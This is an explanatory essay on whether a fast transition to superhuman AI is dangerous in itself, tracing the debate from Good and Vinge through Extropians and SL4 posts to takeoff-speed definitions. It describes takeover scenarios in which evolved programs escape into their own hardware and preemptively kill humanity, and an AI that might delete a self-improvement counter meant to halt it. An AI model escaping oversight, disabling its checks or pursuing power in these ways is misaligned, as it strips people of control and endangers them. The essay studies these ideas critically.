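# Is rapid technological change dangerous in itself? The "speed kills" argument about superhuman AI and the replies to it

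## What does it mean to say that speed itself is dangerous?

The speed argument is that a very fast transition to superhuman intelligence would endanger people whatever goals the new minds had. Most warnings about advanced AI are that a powerful machine might have the wrong goals. Someone who makes the speed argument can assume the machine's goals are good and still expect harm, because people would be unable to keep up with events. The road-safety slogan "speed kills" is a convenient label for the argument. Contributors to two internet mailing lists, Extropians and SL4, debated it around 2000, with Eugen Leitl among those arguing for it. Versions of it appear in current disputes about how quickly AI should advance.

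### Where the idea comes from

The argument starts with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could far outdo any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

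Good's essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He expected the machines to create social problems but thought they might also solve them. He did not say how long the intelligence explosion would take.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made bolder claims about the pace in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the change to be quick, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions by letting animals live or die, while people can test them in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such tests faster still would leave people about as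 far behind as people have left other animals. From the human point of view, Vinge wrote, this would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", and it might be over almost instantly.

The meaning of "singularity" soon shifted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young AI theorist, complained on the Extropians list that people often used the term for the rapid pace of change in general, which was not its historical meaning (*Re: What is the singularity?*, 2001). Vinge had been writing about new kinds of mind. A good deal of later confusion comes from conflating the two ideas.

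The Extropy Institute launched the Extropians list in the 1990s. *A double feature on the Extropians* describes the group as techno-optimist, libertarian and transhumanist, meaning that they favoured using technology to overcome the limits of human biology. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the cryptographer Hal Finney and Yudkowsky among the list's members. SL4 was a narrower offshoot named after "shock level 4", a grade on a scale of how startling a picture of the future is. *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* ties that grade to the implications of superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a list for advanced topics where people preferred not to rehash the basics.

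### Four things called speed

People in this debate use "fast" for at least four different things, and they often answer a claim about one with facts about another.

Speed can mean **how soon superhuman AI arrives**, which forecasters call the question of timelines. When Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a mailing list for people who wanted to bring about the singularity "as fast as possible", he was referring to how soon it would happen, not how abruptly. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, point out that human-level AI could arrive soon and progress beyond it could still be gradual.

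**How fast it improves.** Bostrom gave this a simple form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide, summarises:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. At first people supply the effort. After a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system supplies most of it, and each gain adds to the effort behind the next one. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) compares this to reinvesting the returns on bonds. The total return on a constant investment grows linearly (y = mt), but if the investor buys more bonds with the returns, the holding grows exponentially (dy/dt = my).

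The equation's implications depend on the size of m. The reading guide gives an example where m is tiny. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is too weak to count as an explosion. The loop may be much stronger for AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that it is probably strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In that case, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, without any additional computing power.

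Speed can mean how fast an AI thinks. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2006) imagines that his laboratory finishes a human-level AI at noon one Friday. Everyone goes off to celebrate, leaves the computers running, and comes back at noon on Monday, 72 hours later. If the AI thinks like a person but a million times faster, it has had 72 million hours of subjective time, or over 8,200 years. Bostrom calls such a mind a speed superintelligence, which the EA Forum's entry *Speed superintelligence* defines as a system that does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster.

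The factor of a million is a guess based on hardware. Good expected computers' pulse speed to reach roughly a million times the brain's. Yudkowsky compared chips running at two billion cycles a second with neurons that fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of twenty million. Neither figure is enough to predict how fast a finished mind would run, since the brain does an enormous amount in parallel and one thought might take a computer a great many cycles. Kuipers thought the most likely outcome of the long weekend was a machine driven insane by boredom. Faster thinking also need not be better thinking. Vinge called a speeded-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would add up to a single human insight.

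**The speed at which the world around people changes** is the one that matters to somebody trying to keep a job, run a hospital or write a law. It depends only loosely on the other three. According to the reading guide, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that speeding up thought would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. Sarma and colleagues also treat the spread of AI through the economy as separate from the growth of its abilities. Regulation, liability and the need to build physical things can all delay that spread even while AI's abilities grow quickly in the laboratory.

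Hanson's position shows why a single scale from slow to fast is inadequate. According to Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020), Hanson rejects the idea that one AI project will suddenly outstrip the rest of the world, so people call his view "slow". But he also argues that machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, which would seem fast to anyone living through it.

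Of these, the speed argument is mainly about the speed of improvement and the speed of change in the world. Fast thinking is relevant as a possible cause of both. The date of arrival is a separate issue, but it can affect the others through a "hardware overhang".

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for the case where the software for powerful AI arrives after the world has already built enough computers to run many copies of it. Powerful AI systems would then become numerous almost as soon as the first one appeared. If the software came first, while hardware was still expensive, they would stay rare for a while. The World Wide Web had something like an overhang. It spread so quickly because the computers and modems were already in place, according to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). People use the term loosely, though. One participant in the discussion of *Taboo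 compute overhang* asked friends what the phrase meant and got several different answers.

The leading AI companies do not currently have many idle chips. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that several of them feared they had bought too little computing power. An overhang is still possible, because companies can move busy chips to new work, and a better algorithm could get far more out of the same chips.

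### Hard and soft takeoff

"Takeoff" is the usual word for the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In the glossary at LessWrong, an internet forum where much of this debate has gone on, a soft takeoff lasts years or decades and a hard takeoff lasts minutes, days or months. Bostrom uses three bands, measured in ordinary clock time from a roughly human-level system to one vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined:

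- fast: minutes, hours or days
- moderate: months or years
- slow: decades or centuries

The two schemes differ. A six-month takeoff and a five-year takeoff are both moderate by Bostrom's definition, but by LessWrong's the first is hard and the second is soft.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend), instead defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). On his definition, which Barnett's catalogue gives in full, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output now grows at about 3% a year and takes over two decades to double, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic expansion in history.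 Barnett notes that the definition doesn't cover the view that output will never double in a year, which he calls "no takeoff".

Bostrom measures takeoff speed by how long a machine takes to go from human level to superintelligence, while Christiano measures it by how quickly world output grows, so the same future can get opposite labels. Suppose a company spends three years taking a system from human level to far beyond it and keeps the work in-house, while the world economy grows at its usual rate. The company then releases the system, and world output doubles within twelve months. This is a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's classification and a soft one in LessWrong's glossary, but it is fast by Christiano's definition because no four-year doubling came first. Now suppose instead that weaker AI tools spread everywhere and double world output over four years, after which a new system goes from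 human level to superintelligence in two days. That takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition but falls in Bostrom's fastest category.

Fast change can still be smooth. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The forecast has no sudden jumps, but Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though every point is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

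Clock time may be the wrong measure of danger. Barnett describes Tobias Baumann's proposal to use "political time", which adjusts for the rate of social change. Five years is a long time if a society can pass laws and retrain people in two years, but not if it needs twenty.

### Testing the claim

A hard takeoff could go wrong because it was fast or because the system had bad goals. Stories about runaway AI usually include both, so it is difficult to tell which caused the harm. We can separate them by holding the goals fixed and varying the speed. A system is aligned if its goals match what the people it affects would want (the early mailing lists said "Friendly AI"), and misaligned if they do not. Combining aligned or misaligned goals with a fast or slow takeoff gives four cases.

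| | Aligned system | Misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Harmful, if the speed argument is right | Harmful, with little time to notice or correct it |
| **Slow takeoff** | The case to compare it with | Harmful, with more time to notice and correct it |

The claim that speed is dangerous in itself means that people would be worse off in the fast and aligned cell than in the cell below it, where the goals are just as good but the transition is slower. The outcomes in the right-hand column cannot establish this, however frightening they are.

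A weaker but similar-sounding claim is that speed makes misalignment more likely, or harder to correct once it has happened. LessWrong's glossary makes this claim when it describes hard takeoff as more precarious because an AI would gain power rapidly without human control and might turn out unfriendly. Vinge's line about a runaway can naturally be read the same way. Someone could accept this claim and still think a fast takeoff by an aligned system would be perfectly safe.

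A little notation makes the difference exact. For a takeoff of a given speed, let *p* be the probability that the system is misaligned, *M* the expected harm if it is, and *A* the expected harm if it is aligned. Then

expected harm = *p* × *M* + (1 − *p*) × *A*

The speed argument is that *A* is larger for a fast takeoff than for a slow one. The weaker claim is that *p*, *M*, or both are larger. Raising any of the three makes a fast takeoff worse (so long as misaligned systems do more harm than aligned ones), so people switch between the claims without noticing.

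If only the weaker claim is true, a reliable method of aligning AI would remove this reason for going slowly, because *p* would fall to nearly zero and *M* would hardly matter. If the speed argument is true, people would still need to worry about pace even after solving alignment.

For this test, "aligned" has to describe what a system is trying to do. If it meant "never causes harm", the fast and aligned cell would be safe by definition, leaving nothing to argue about. A system with excellent goals can still be mistaken about the facts, and it may have to share the world with other systems that are moving just as fast.

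## How did the early singularity debates argue that speed was the danger?

In September 1998, members of the Extropians list spent two weeks discussing Vinge's idea of the singularity. Hanson asked why faster computers should speed up progress. He pointed out that human progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years, although brains ran no faster than before, and that rates of progress had hardly changed over the last century, although computers had become far faster. Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that economic growth might be the wrong thing to measure. He argued that laboratories could produce new ideas much faster than society could absorb them, because people are conservative and already own a great deal of older technology. Some people would push ahead as fast as they could, some would hang back, and others would try to hold society together, a situation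 Finney called "social shear".

In mechanics, shear is one layer of a material sliding past the next. Finney added in brackets that "shear strain often resolves itself catastrophically", as rock does when a fault slips. For Finney, the strain comes from groups of people moving at different speeds. The danger doesn't depend on machines having bad goals, or any goals, so this is strictly a speed argument, although he gave it only a few sentences.

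Hanson disagreed, writing that there have always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the rate at which society absorbs change has long limited growth. That is a good answer to anyone who assumes that faster laboratories must mean a faster-changing world, but a weaker one to Finney, who worried about the gap between the people at the front and the people at the back. If laboratories speed up tenfold and everyone else absorbs change at the old rate, that gap may widen even if daily life changes no faster on average. Hanson's limit also holds only while people have to put new technology into use, so it wouldn't apply to machines that could build and run things for themselves.

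Eugene Leitl (later Eugen) had posted a harsher version that July. He wrote that new generations of evolved software might appear every microsecond or less, and that the software might be able to rebuild material things within minutes or hours, so humanity "doesn't have the ghost of a chance to adapt". He expected people to perceive a cataclysm at best, and at worst to be extinct and perceive nothing. He did not say what goals the software would have or, in the surviving passage, what would kill everyone. Another post that month gave a possible cause. A new superintelligence could get itself near-optimal hardware in a few days and then copy itself exponentially, so that even an indifferent one would look to the people in its way like a "Blight", the malign superintelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*.

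### Over before anyone could panic

In August 1999 a newcomer to the list asked what people meant by "surviving" the singularity. Leitl answered that the times might get too interesting for "monkeys", his usual word for humans, and that surviving meant "crossing a sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky replied that this was untrue. Given a worldwide computer network, some code for a seed AI (an AI built to rewrite and improve itself) and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory connected to the internet, he wrote, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic", though he added, "Or at least that's the idea."

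In the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky estimated that the singularity would come between one hour and one year after somebody built an AI with superhuman technical ability. Riots, bank runs and emergency laws all need days or weeks to develop, so a transition that finished in an afternoon would leave no time for them.

Both men agreed that the change could be extremely fast, but Leitl thought this made it worse, while Yudkowsky thought it might make it better. Yudkowsky was right that some harms, such as panic, depend on how long a disturbance lasts. But people also have to live in the world the transition leaves behind, and a very short transition gives them no say in it. Leitl's post of July 1998 had already listed a change too quick for anyone to notice as the worst case.

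They also disagreed about how AI would come into being, which turned out to matter more. Leitl wrote in September 1999 that AI would be comparatively easy to get by artificial life methods, meaning programs that vary, compete and reproduce, and that AI written by human programmers would "never become relevant". Yudkowsky was planning to write an AI. Someone who expects to write an AI has much more reason to hope they can also write its goals than someone who expects it to evolve.

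In the same thread Leitl explained why he didn't think people could keep up by improving themselves. Another member had mentioned a gene that made mice more intelligent. Leitl estimated that even if the technique worked in humans, won ethical approval and became common, it would have no measurable effect for 25 to 30 years, and each further round of improvement would take another two decades.

### Joy and relinquishment

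The idea that some technologies were moving too fast reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that these differ from older weapons because their products, such as robots or engineered organisms, can copy themselves, while a bomb goes off only once. He also argued that these technologies need no rare materials or large facilities, so a small group with the right knowledge could do enormous damage.

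Joy's remedy was "relinquishment", which he defined as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to stop developing biological weapons and the international treaties against biological and chemical weapons that followed. He admitted that policing the new technologies would be harder, because they are mostly commercial, and would need inspection on an unprecedented scale.

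Joy's essay raises speed several times, but his case doesn't depend on it. He wrote that humanity was entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes", that the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication could come suddenly, and that the history of the atomic bomb showed the danger of things moving too fast. The computer designer Danny Hillis, hearing his fears, told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured. He thought "small, individually sensible advances" could add up to great power and great danger, and slower development would still produce self-replicating weapons.

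Most prominent Extropians disliked the essay. Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, rejected it within weeks in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (More, 2000), placing Joy in a centuries-old line of "theocrats, autocrats, and technocrats" who had attacked the pursuit of knowledge. Leitl's view was unusual on the list because he wanted the same superhuman future as More but feared the route to it nearly as much as Joy did.

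### Putting on the brakes

That view appeared in September 2000 in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?". J. R. Molloy had suggested that people with machine enhancements could watch for AI programs running out of control. Samantha Atkins quoted Leitl's answer at length in a reply. Leitl argued that an enhanced person's biological parts would slow them down, and that good brain implants would take too long to develop. Runaway programs would exploit all the capacity human programmers had left unused on the global network. They would improve by competing with one another and through people's attempts to shut them down. By the time the best of them were slightly past the human level, they would have escaped into hardware of their own design, and before that they would probably have killed everyone "just to be on the safe side". Leitl said he would do the same in their place.

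He told Molloy that the plan for enhanced watchmen assumed a slow, soft singularity in which people and machines merged gradually enough for nearly everyone to follow. He thought this was possible but unlikely.

Molloy asked how Leitl would instead make sure that AIs stayed friendly, and Leitl replied that he knew of no method. He thought the one thing that might work was to build no AI by evolutionary methods until "mature uploads" existed. An upload is a human mind copied into software, which could in principle run faster than a brain and improve itself as an AI could. Leitl wanted to slow the transition, bring as many people as possible into a form that could compete, and then let the transition accelerate. He hoped that some of these people would look after those who stayed behind, such as the Amish, who would otherwise go extinct.

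He also wrote that relinquishment "doesn't work, at least not sustainably", but that speeding up some technologies while holding back another "*might* save our ass in the end" (his emphasis).

Leitl and Joy disagreed about more than the length of the delay. Joy wanted limits on three whole fields of technology, with no date for lifting them, while Leitl wanted to hold back one way of building AI and speed up research on uploading. Leitl saw uploading as the way to safety, but Joy considered it one of the dangers because he thought people who moved their minds into machines might lose their humanity. They could have supported the same moratorium on evolved AI and still disagreed completely about how to use the time.

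Atkins accepted much of the worry but saw no reason for the programs to kill everyone. She argued that they would soon be so capable that people could no longer threaten them, that humans would have useful knowledge of how to run real societies, and that it is logically possible for a machine to care about another intelligent species. She also doubted that biology would be such a handicap, since an enhanced person could direct several software agents that each ran at full speed.

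She then wondered whether people could make the singularity slow enough to avoid some of the hazards of a hard one. She didn't know how, but she had no strong reason to think it impossible, so she thought it best "to proceed as if the slower Singularity is what we are dealing with". That might give people somewhat more control for somewhat longer, which could decide whether billions lived or died. The reasoning is sensible if preparation helps in the slow case and nothing helps in the fast one. It is worse advice if some preparations, such as working out a system's goals before anyone switches it on, matter most when there will be no time later, because someone counting on a slow transition will be tempted to postpone them.

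A list member called Emlyn asked what a slow singularity would be, and Michael Lorrey answered by defining both a fast and a slow one. In a fast singularity, the first smarter-than-human AI or upload far surpasses everyone else within days, weeks or months. In a slow one, people first spend a long period adding capabilities to their own minds, until the original body is such a small part of the person that its death might go unnoticed. Lorrey thought the slow one more likely. Natasha Vita-More, an artist on the list, described something similar, in which no alarms went off and the machines never left people far behind. Both descriptions are about the gap between people and machines, so even very quick progress could count as slow for Lorrey if people were the ones progressing.

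Emlyn objected that a singularity is fast by definition and that exponential growth "doesn't really have a slow option". The second claim is mistaken, because exponential growth can be slow if the growth rate is low. A quantity that grows according to dy/dt = my doubles every (ln 2)/m units of time. If m is 0.03 a year, it doubles about every 23 years, and if m is 8.3 a year, it doubles every month. People could adapt to the slower growth much more easily.

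Emlyn's better objection was that no committee decides how fast technology advances. The pace emerges from research and commerce all over the world, so the only choices seemed to be a "Draconian crack down on everything technological" or accepting whatever pace resulted. Emlyn did think that people might influence the starting conditions. But Leitl's plan needed much more than that, because someone had to slow development down, and he had not said who.

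### "I do not care what the AIs want"

Leitl made his fullest case on 30 April 2001, in reply to a list member who had asked what programming tools an AI project would need. Leitl told him that an AI is too complex for people to write. They would have to set the conditions and let the system work out its own design, and a truly smart system would soon have no use for "slow and stupid" human guardians. He advised against letting one loose in the present world because doing so "would be literally the end of the world".

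The argument continued the same day under the heading "Keeping AI at bay". In a passage that Yudkowsky quoted in his reply, Leitl wrote that he did not care what the AIs wanted if they were big, fast, powerful, growing exponentially and had their own agendas, even "unbiased" ones. He expected AIs subject to evolution to be like this very soon. He called the attempt a monumentally bad idea because it carried a non-negligible chance of catastrophe. He said Joy was right about this but mocked Joy's term, "relinquishment", and wanted people to "just hold the horses until we're ready."

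The writer Damien Broderick asked how anyone would know when they were ready. Leitl said that he meant reducing people's vulnerability, and then explained what they were vulnerable to. Together with his other posts, the explanation comes to this:

1. Hardware improves much faster than programmers' ability to use it, so the world's networked computers contain a large and growing amount of wasted capacity. (*Speed: this is the fuel for a sudden jump.*)
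2. Somebody will breed programs that use the capacity far better and will release them into the network, deliberately or by accident. (*Evolution.*)
3. The programs will multiply exponentially and will get better at improving themselves as they do so. (*Speed, with evolution as the mechanism.*)
4. People will be too slow to stop the programs or to keep up with them. (*Speed.*)
5. The programs that survive will be the ones best at spreading, and they will take over the resources people live on without regard for people. (*Evolution and indifference.*)
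6. People will therefore lose control, and soon afterwards may die as "a simple side effect of the new ecology's metabolism". (*Conclusion.*)

In the September 2000 story, the programs deliberately wiped people out as a precaution. Step 6 of the May 2001 account didn't require anyone to be hostile, because people died as a side effect, roughly as insects die when a builder clears a field.

Uploading could not simply overtake all this, because it is hard. The brain has no tidy design that an engineer could extract, so the first uploads would have to simulate neurons at a low level and would run many orders of magnitude less efficiently than an AI that had evolved to fit the same hardware. Some people would also refuse to be uploaded, and Leitl seriously considered copying them against their will and giving them a day or two to decide whether to terminate the copy. This alarming proposal shows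 that his rescue plan had a speed problem of its own, since people in a hurry to save everyone may not wait for consent.

### How much of this is about speed?

Anders Sandberg, another regular on the list, agreed that hardware was running ahead of software. But he objected to Leitl's assumption that software would stay bad until one "fateful quantum leap", arguing that it might well improve gradually. If hardware progress stalled for a while, for instance, companies would have a strong financial reason to use their existing machines better.

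"Of course I made a hidden assumption," Leitl answered. He was extrapolating from four or five decades in which software had lagged, and he thought the computing field was too conservative to change soon. He expected a jump because evolving programs could improve their own way of mutating and could seize the computers of the whole network. He said the explosion would be prevented if a few unorthodox researchers got impressive results early, because everyone would rush to copy them and the unused capacity would disappear before anything could exploit it all at once. He thought an early internet worm that evolved and crashed the network would be "very favourable", because people would repair the holes and make the network tougher.

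Sandberg continued to object. In his experience, getting programs to evolve their own mutation methods was very hard, and he had seen no evidence that large amounts of computing power alone would produce smarter behaviour. The next day Leitl accepted that computing power would achieve nothing from the wrong starting point, and that getting past the initial barrier "might take several decades of hard work". Damien Sullivan thought an evolved AI would be a cryptic mess of code and would have trouble understanding itself well enough to improve. Leitl replied that a large population of these messes would all be hacking themselves and the hardware they ran on, and that people would "very rapidly" shrink to points in the landscape.

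The concession about decades concerns only when the takeoff starts, and a takeoff that starts in 2040 can still be over in a week. The point about gradual software weakens Leitl's argument more, because without a sudden jump he loses his main reason for thinking that the change would be too fast for anyone to keep up.

A quarter of a century later, his premises have a mixed record. He was right that nobody would write a powerful AI by hand. But instead of breeding one from competing populations of programs, companies train large neural networks on text and other data that people produced, adjusting the networks step by step to reduce their errors. The leading companies also have few idle chips for a new program to take over.

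Even if he had been right about all of it, the argument would not show that speed is dangerous regardless of what the AIs want. Removing one part of the argument at a time makes this clear.

Programs that were indifferent to people and better at competing could displace them even if the programs took centuries to spread. Leitl himself had argued in October 2000 that when two populations of unequal fitness share the same space, one of them is "going to bite the dust", and that a spreading species tries to fill every niche it can reach. He gave no timetable for either claim. Joy quotes an example of slow replacement from the roboticist Hans Moravec. After North and South America joined at Panama, the northern mammals took a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials, which is far slower than a hard takeoff. A slower transition would help people only if they used the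 time to protect themselves, for example by passing laws, strengthening their defences or becoming uploads.

If the programs are still fast but care about people, people still lose track of events and probably lose control of them. But the argument no longer implies that they die, because programs that wanted people to live would leave them the resources to do it. In the notation used earlier, Leitl gave reasons to think that *p* is close to 1, since evolution would choose the goals, and that *M* is higher when the takeoff is fast. He said much less about *A*, the harm from a fast system with good goals. A powerful system with an "unbiased" agenda would be neutral about whether people survive, so it would not be aligned with them.

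One part of Leitl's story comes close to a pure speed argument, and it involves no AI. At the end of his reply to Broderick, he called his own plan "iffy". The people who uploaded first might grow impatient and refuse to wait for the rest, "in which case we're dead meat, too". They would be people with human upbringings and presumably with friends and relatives among those not yet uploaded. They would become dangerous because they had got ahead. Their impatience would also be partly to blame, but impatience is an ordinary flaw that does no great harm among people who all live at the same speed.

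### Yudkowsky's arithmetic

Yudkowsky replied within hours of the "I do not care" post. He answered the remark itself only with links to his work on designing an AI with benevolent goals, which *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) sets out. The rest of his reply was about risk.

People cannot get rid of every threat to human survival, he argued, so they should try to make the total as small as possible, and sometimes that means accepting one danger in order to avoid a larger one. The order of inventions can matter. He wanted Friendly AI to come before advanced nanotechnology, because success with Friendly AI would help people survive nanotechnology more than the other way round. Somebody who can't tolerate any such risk will choose badly, and he illustrated this with numbers. Compare a policy that has a 1% chance of removing the risk and a 99% chance of leaving a 60% risk with a policy that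 carries a 20% risk for certain:

first policy: 0.01 × 0% + 0.99 × 60% = 59.4%

second policy: 1.00 × 20% = 20%

The first policy is almost three times as dangerous. It looks attractive only to someone who treats a 60% risk and a 20% risk as equally unacceptable, because the only difference left is that the first policy offers a 1% chance of perfect safety and the second offers none. Yudkowsky thought this was the emotion behind Joy's essay. The 60% stood for what might happen if relinquishment failed, for example if rogue groups built AI or nanotechnology in secret.

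The arithmetic is correct, and it undermines Leitl's argument that a non-negligible chance of disaster was reason enough to hold off. If holding off also carries a non-negligible chance of disaster, his rule excludes both choices and can't be used to pick one.

But the conclusion depends on the inputs, and Yudkowsky made them up to illustrate a point. Let *q* be the probability that slowing down works, *s* the risk if it works, *f* the risk if it fails, and *g* the risk of going straight ahead. When *f* is greater than *s*, slowing down is the safer policy if

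*q* > (*f* − *g*) / (*f* − *s*)

With his figures of 60%, 20% and 0%, trying to slow down lowers the overall risk only if it works more than two times in three. If a failed attempt raised the risk only to 25%, the threshold would be one in five. So the dispute is about how likely a slowdown is to succeed and how much harm a failed one does, and the example doesn't establish either.

The calculation also leaves out speed. It uses the same 20% for going ahead whether the transition takes an afternoon or thirty years, but Leitl claimed that this number depends on the pace. Yudkowsky was also evaluating Joy's policy, which aims to avoid the danger altogether, while Leitl wanted a delay that would end once people were less vulnerable. Such a delay can partially succeed. Ten extra years might bring some of the benefit even if uploads were still not ready.

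Leitl ended his post by asking whether delay was too much to ask. Yudkowsky answered that it was, unless Leitl could show how delay would make people safer, and do so as thoroughly as Yudkowsky had argued the opposite. This was a fair demand, because delay makes people safer only if somebody does something useful with the extra time and dangerous projects elsewhere don't use it to catch up. Later writers have built models of this trade-off.

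Replying to Broderick the next day, Leitl said the extra time would be spent learning how to make efficient uploads and moving people into them, so that when fast AI did arrive, it would meet minds that could keep up. He never explained how to stop a secret project, which was the danger Yudkowsky had named. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on that point, but he did not answer the claim that a fast transition is more dangerous than a slow one.

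### A softer edge

Leitl put his view more simply a year later, on 14 May 2002, when he replied to another list member, Lee Corbin. Corbin had written that it was very important to develop AIs with a built-in incentive to be reasonably nice to humans. Leitl answered that "reasonably nice" was not enough. The constraints on such a system would have to hold without fail as it grew enormously more complex, and its makers would also have to keep it from evolving, because selection would otherwise change the goals they had given it. He thought the best hope was to "dull the edge, so that more people can make it". With a soft enough edge, the transition might be very smooth, but "making the edge harder multiplies the risks".

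That is about as close as anyone on the list came to a slogan. The phrase "speed kills" appears in none of the posts quoted here, and searches have found no early use of it in the singularity debate, so there is no good reason to credit it to Leitl or anyone else in these threads.

The 2002 post also gives a new reason to fear a gap. Leitl wrote that past a certain point, two-way communication between the advanced and the less advanced would stop, and after that the gap could only grow. He blamed their different time scales and the advanced side's loss of any incentive to talk. Better values could restore the incentive, which depends on what the advanced minds want. But the difference in time scale would be a nuisance even to a mind eager to stay in touch, since it might wait the equivalent of years for a person to finish a sentence.

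## Would a fast system with good values be safe?

A fast mind that cared about slow people could wait for them, and the main rebuttal to the speed argument builds on this idea:

1. An AI can improve quickly without changing the world quickly.
2. Sudden upheaval is bad for people, so an AI that shared their values would count upheaval as a cost.
3. The AI could therefore think fast and act slowly, and use the extra thinking to find gentler ways of getting things done.

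In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky wrote that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness", and that an AI unsure whether it had outgrown some kind of mistake would find it "no great hardship" to wait a bit.

The reasoning has a simple mathematical core. A system that can act quickly can also act slowly, so it can choose any plan that a slow system could, and some others as well. If it picks the least harmful plan, then

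harm from the fast system = min(best fast plan, best slow plan) ≤ best slow plan

Suppose the best slow plan does 3 units of harm. A fast system with good values would pick that plan if the best fast plan does 8 units, and the fast plan if it does only 1. So *A*, the expected harm from an aligned system, can't be higher for a fast takeoff than for a slow one.

This is a good rebuttal as long as the system judges the plans correctly, counts the right things as harm and is free to choose the slow plan. It also relies on sudden change being bad for people, so anyone who makes it agrees with the other side that the world shouldn't change too fast, and expects the AI to prevent that.

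### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky had a different reason for proposing that an AI slow down. He argued that a hard takeoff becomes possible once an AI has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code, neither of which depends on how good its values are. An AI might therefore be able to take off before its programmers had finished teaching it what to care about. In that case, he wanted it to wait for them to finish, which he called a "controlled ascent" and summed up as "Slow down and ask for directions."

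For a primitive AI, a counter that tracks its changes to itself would be enough of a safeguard. If the AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day, it could be programmed to stop and alert the programmers once it has made 50,000 without a programmer's approval. If the count still reaches 51,000, the AI saves its state and shuts down. The program checks the counter after every improvement because a fast machine could make a very large number of them in an hour.

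Yudkowsky pointed out that the counter would miss a takeoff that consisted of a few enormous improvements or finished within the first 50,000. The AI might also mistake the counter for a bug and delete it. So a more mature AI would need to agree with the reason for stopping, which is that too much self-improvement without outside guidance might lead it away from Friendliness. As unchecked improvements accumulated, the value it placed on improving further would fall from, say, +1000 to −100, and it would choose to stop.

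The pause couldn't last indefinitely, because the AI would eventually understand people well enough to predict anything the programmers might tell it, and asking them would add nothing. Yudkowsky also thought the available time would depend on the public mood. If news of a takeoff was likely to cause a global panic, he wanted the project to tell one expert adviser and nobody else, not even Yudkowsky himself.

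Controlled ascent gives people time to check the AI's values, so it reduces *p*, the probability of misalignment. It has much less effect on *A*, because an AI that has passed the check may go as fast as it likes. Yudkowsky saw no good reason why a Friendly AI should not "race at maximum speed" to superintelligence and the greatest material power it could get. This view depended on the claim that only humans can be corrupted by power, and he wanted the AI to be able to decide against racing.

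The changes in Yudkowsky's sketch of what would follow are rapid. The AI develops nanotechnology by the quickest physical route, turns itself into a sort of operating system for the solar system, and sends tiny machines across the Earth. It then lets everyone choose between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the solar system, and staying on Earth, perhaps just to think about it. Yudkowsky borrowed the word "pedestrians" for those who stay. They are slow, but they have rights, and "You can't just run them over." People can control the pace of their own change but not that of the world around them.

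### Leaving people room to steer

Three years later he was more cautious. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. He illustrated the idea with a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so someone who wants to help him will try to get him box B.

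Several parts of the proposal leave people some control over their future. Where humanity's future wishes are still unsettled, the AI should keep the options open and wait for people to decide. If the wishes are too chaotic to work out, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want the AI to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the future to them. His one piece of advice for humanity was to "take it sloooow" after the singularity.

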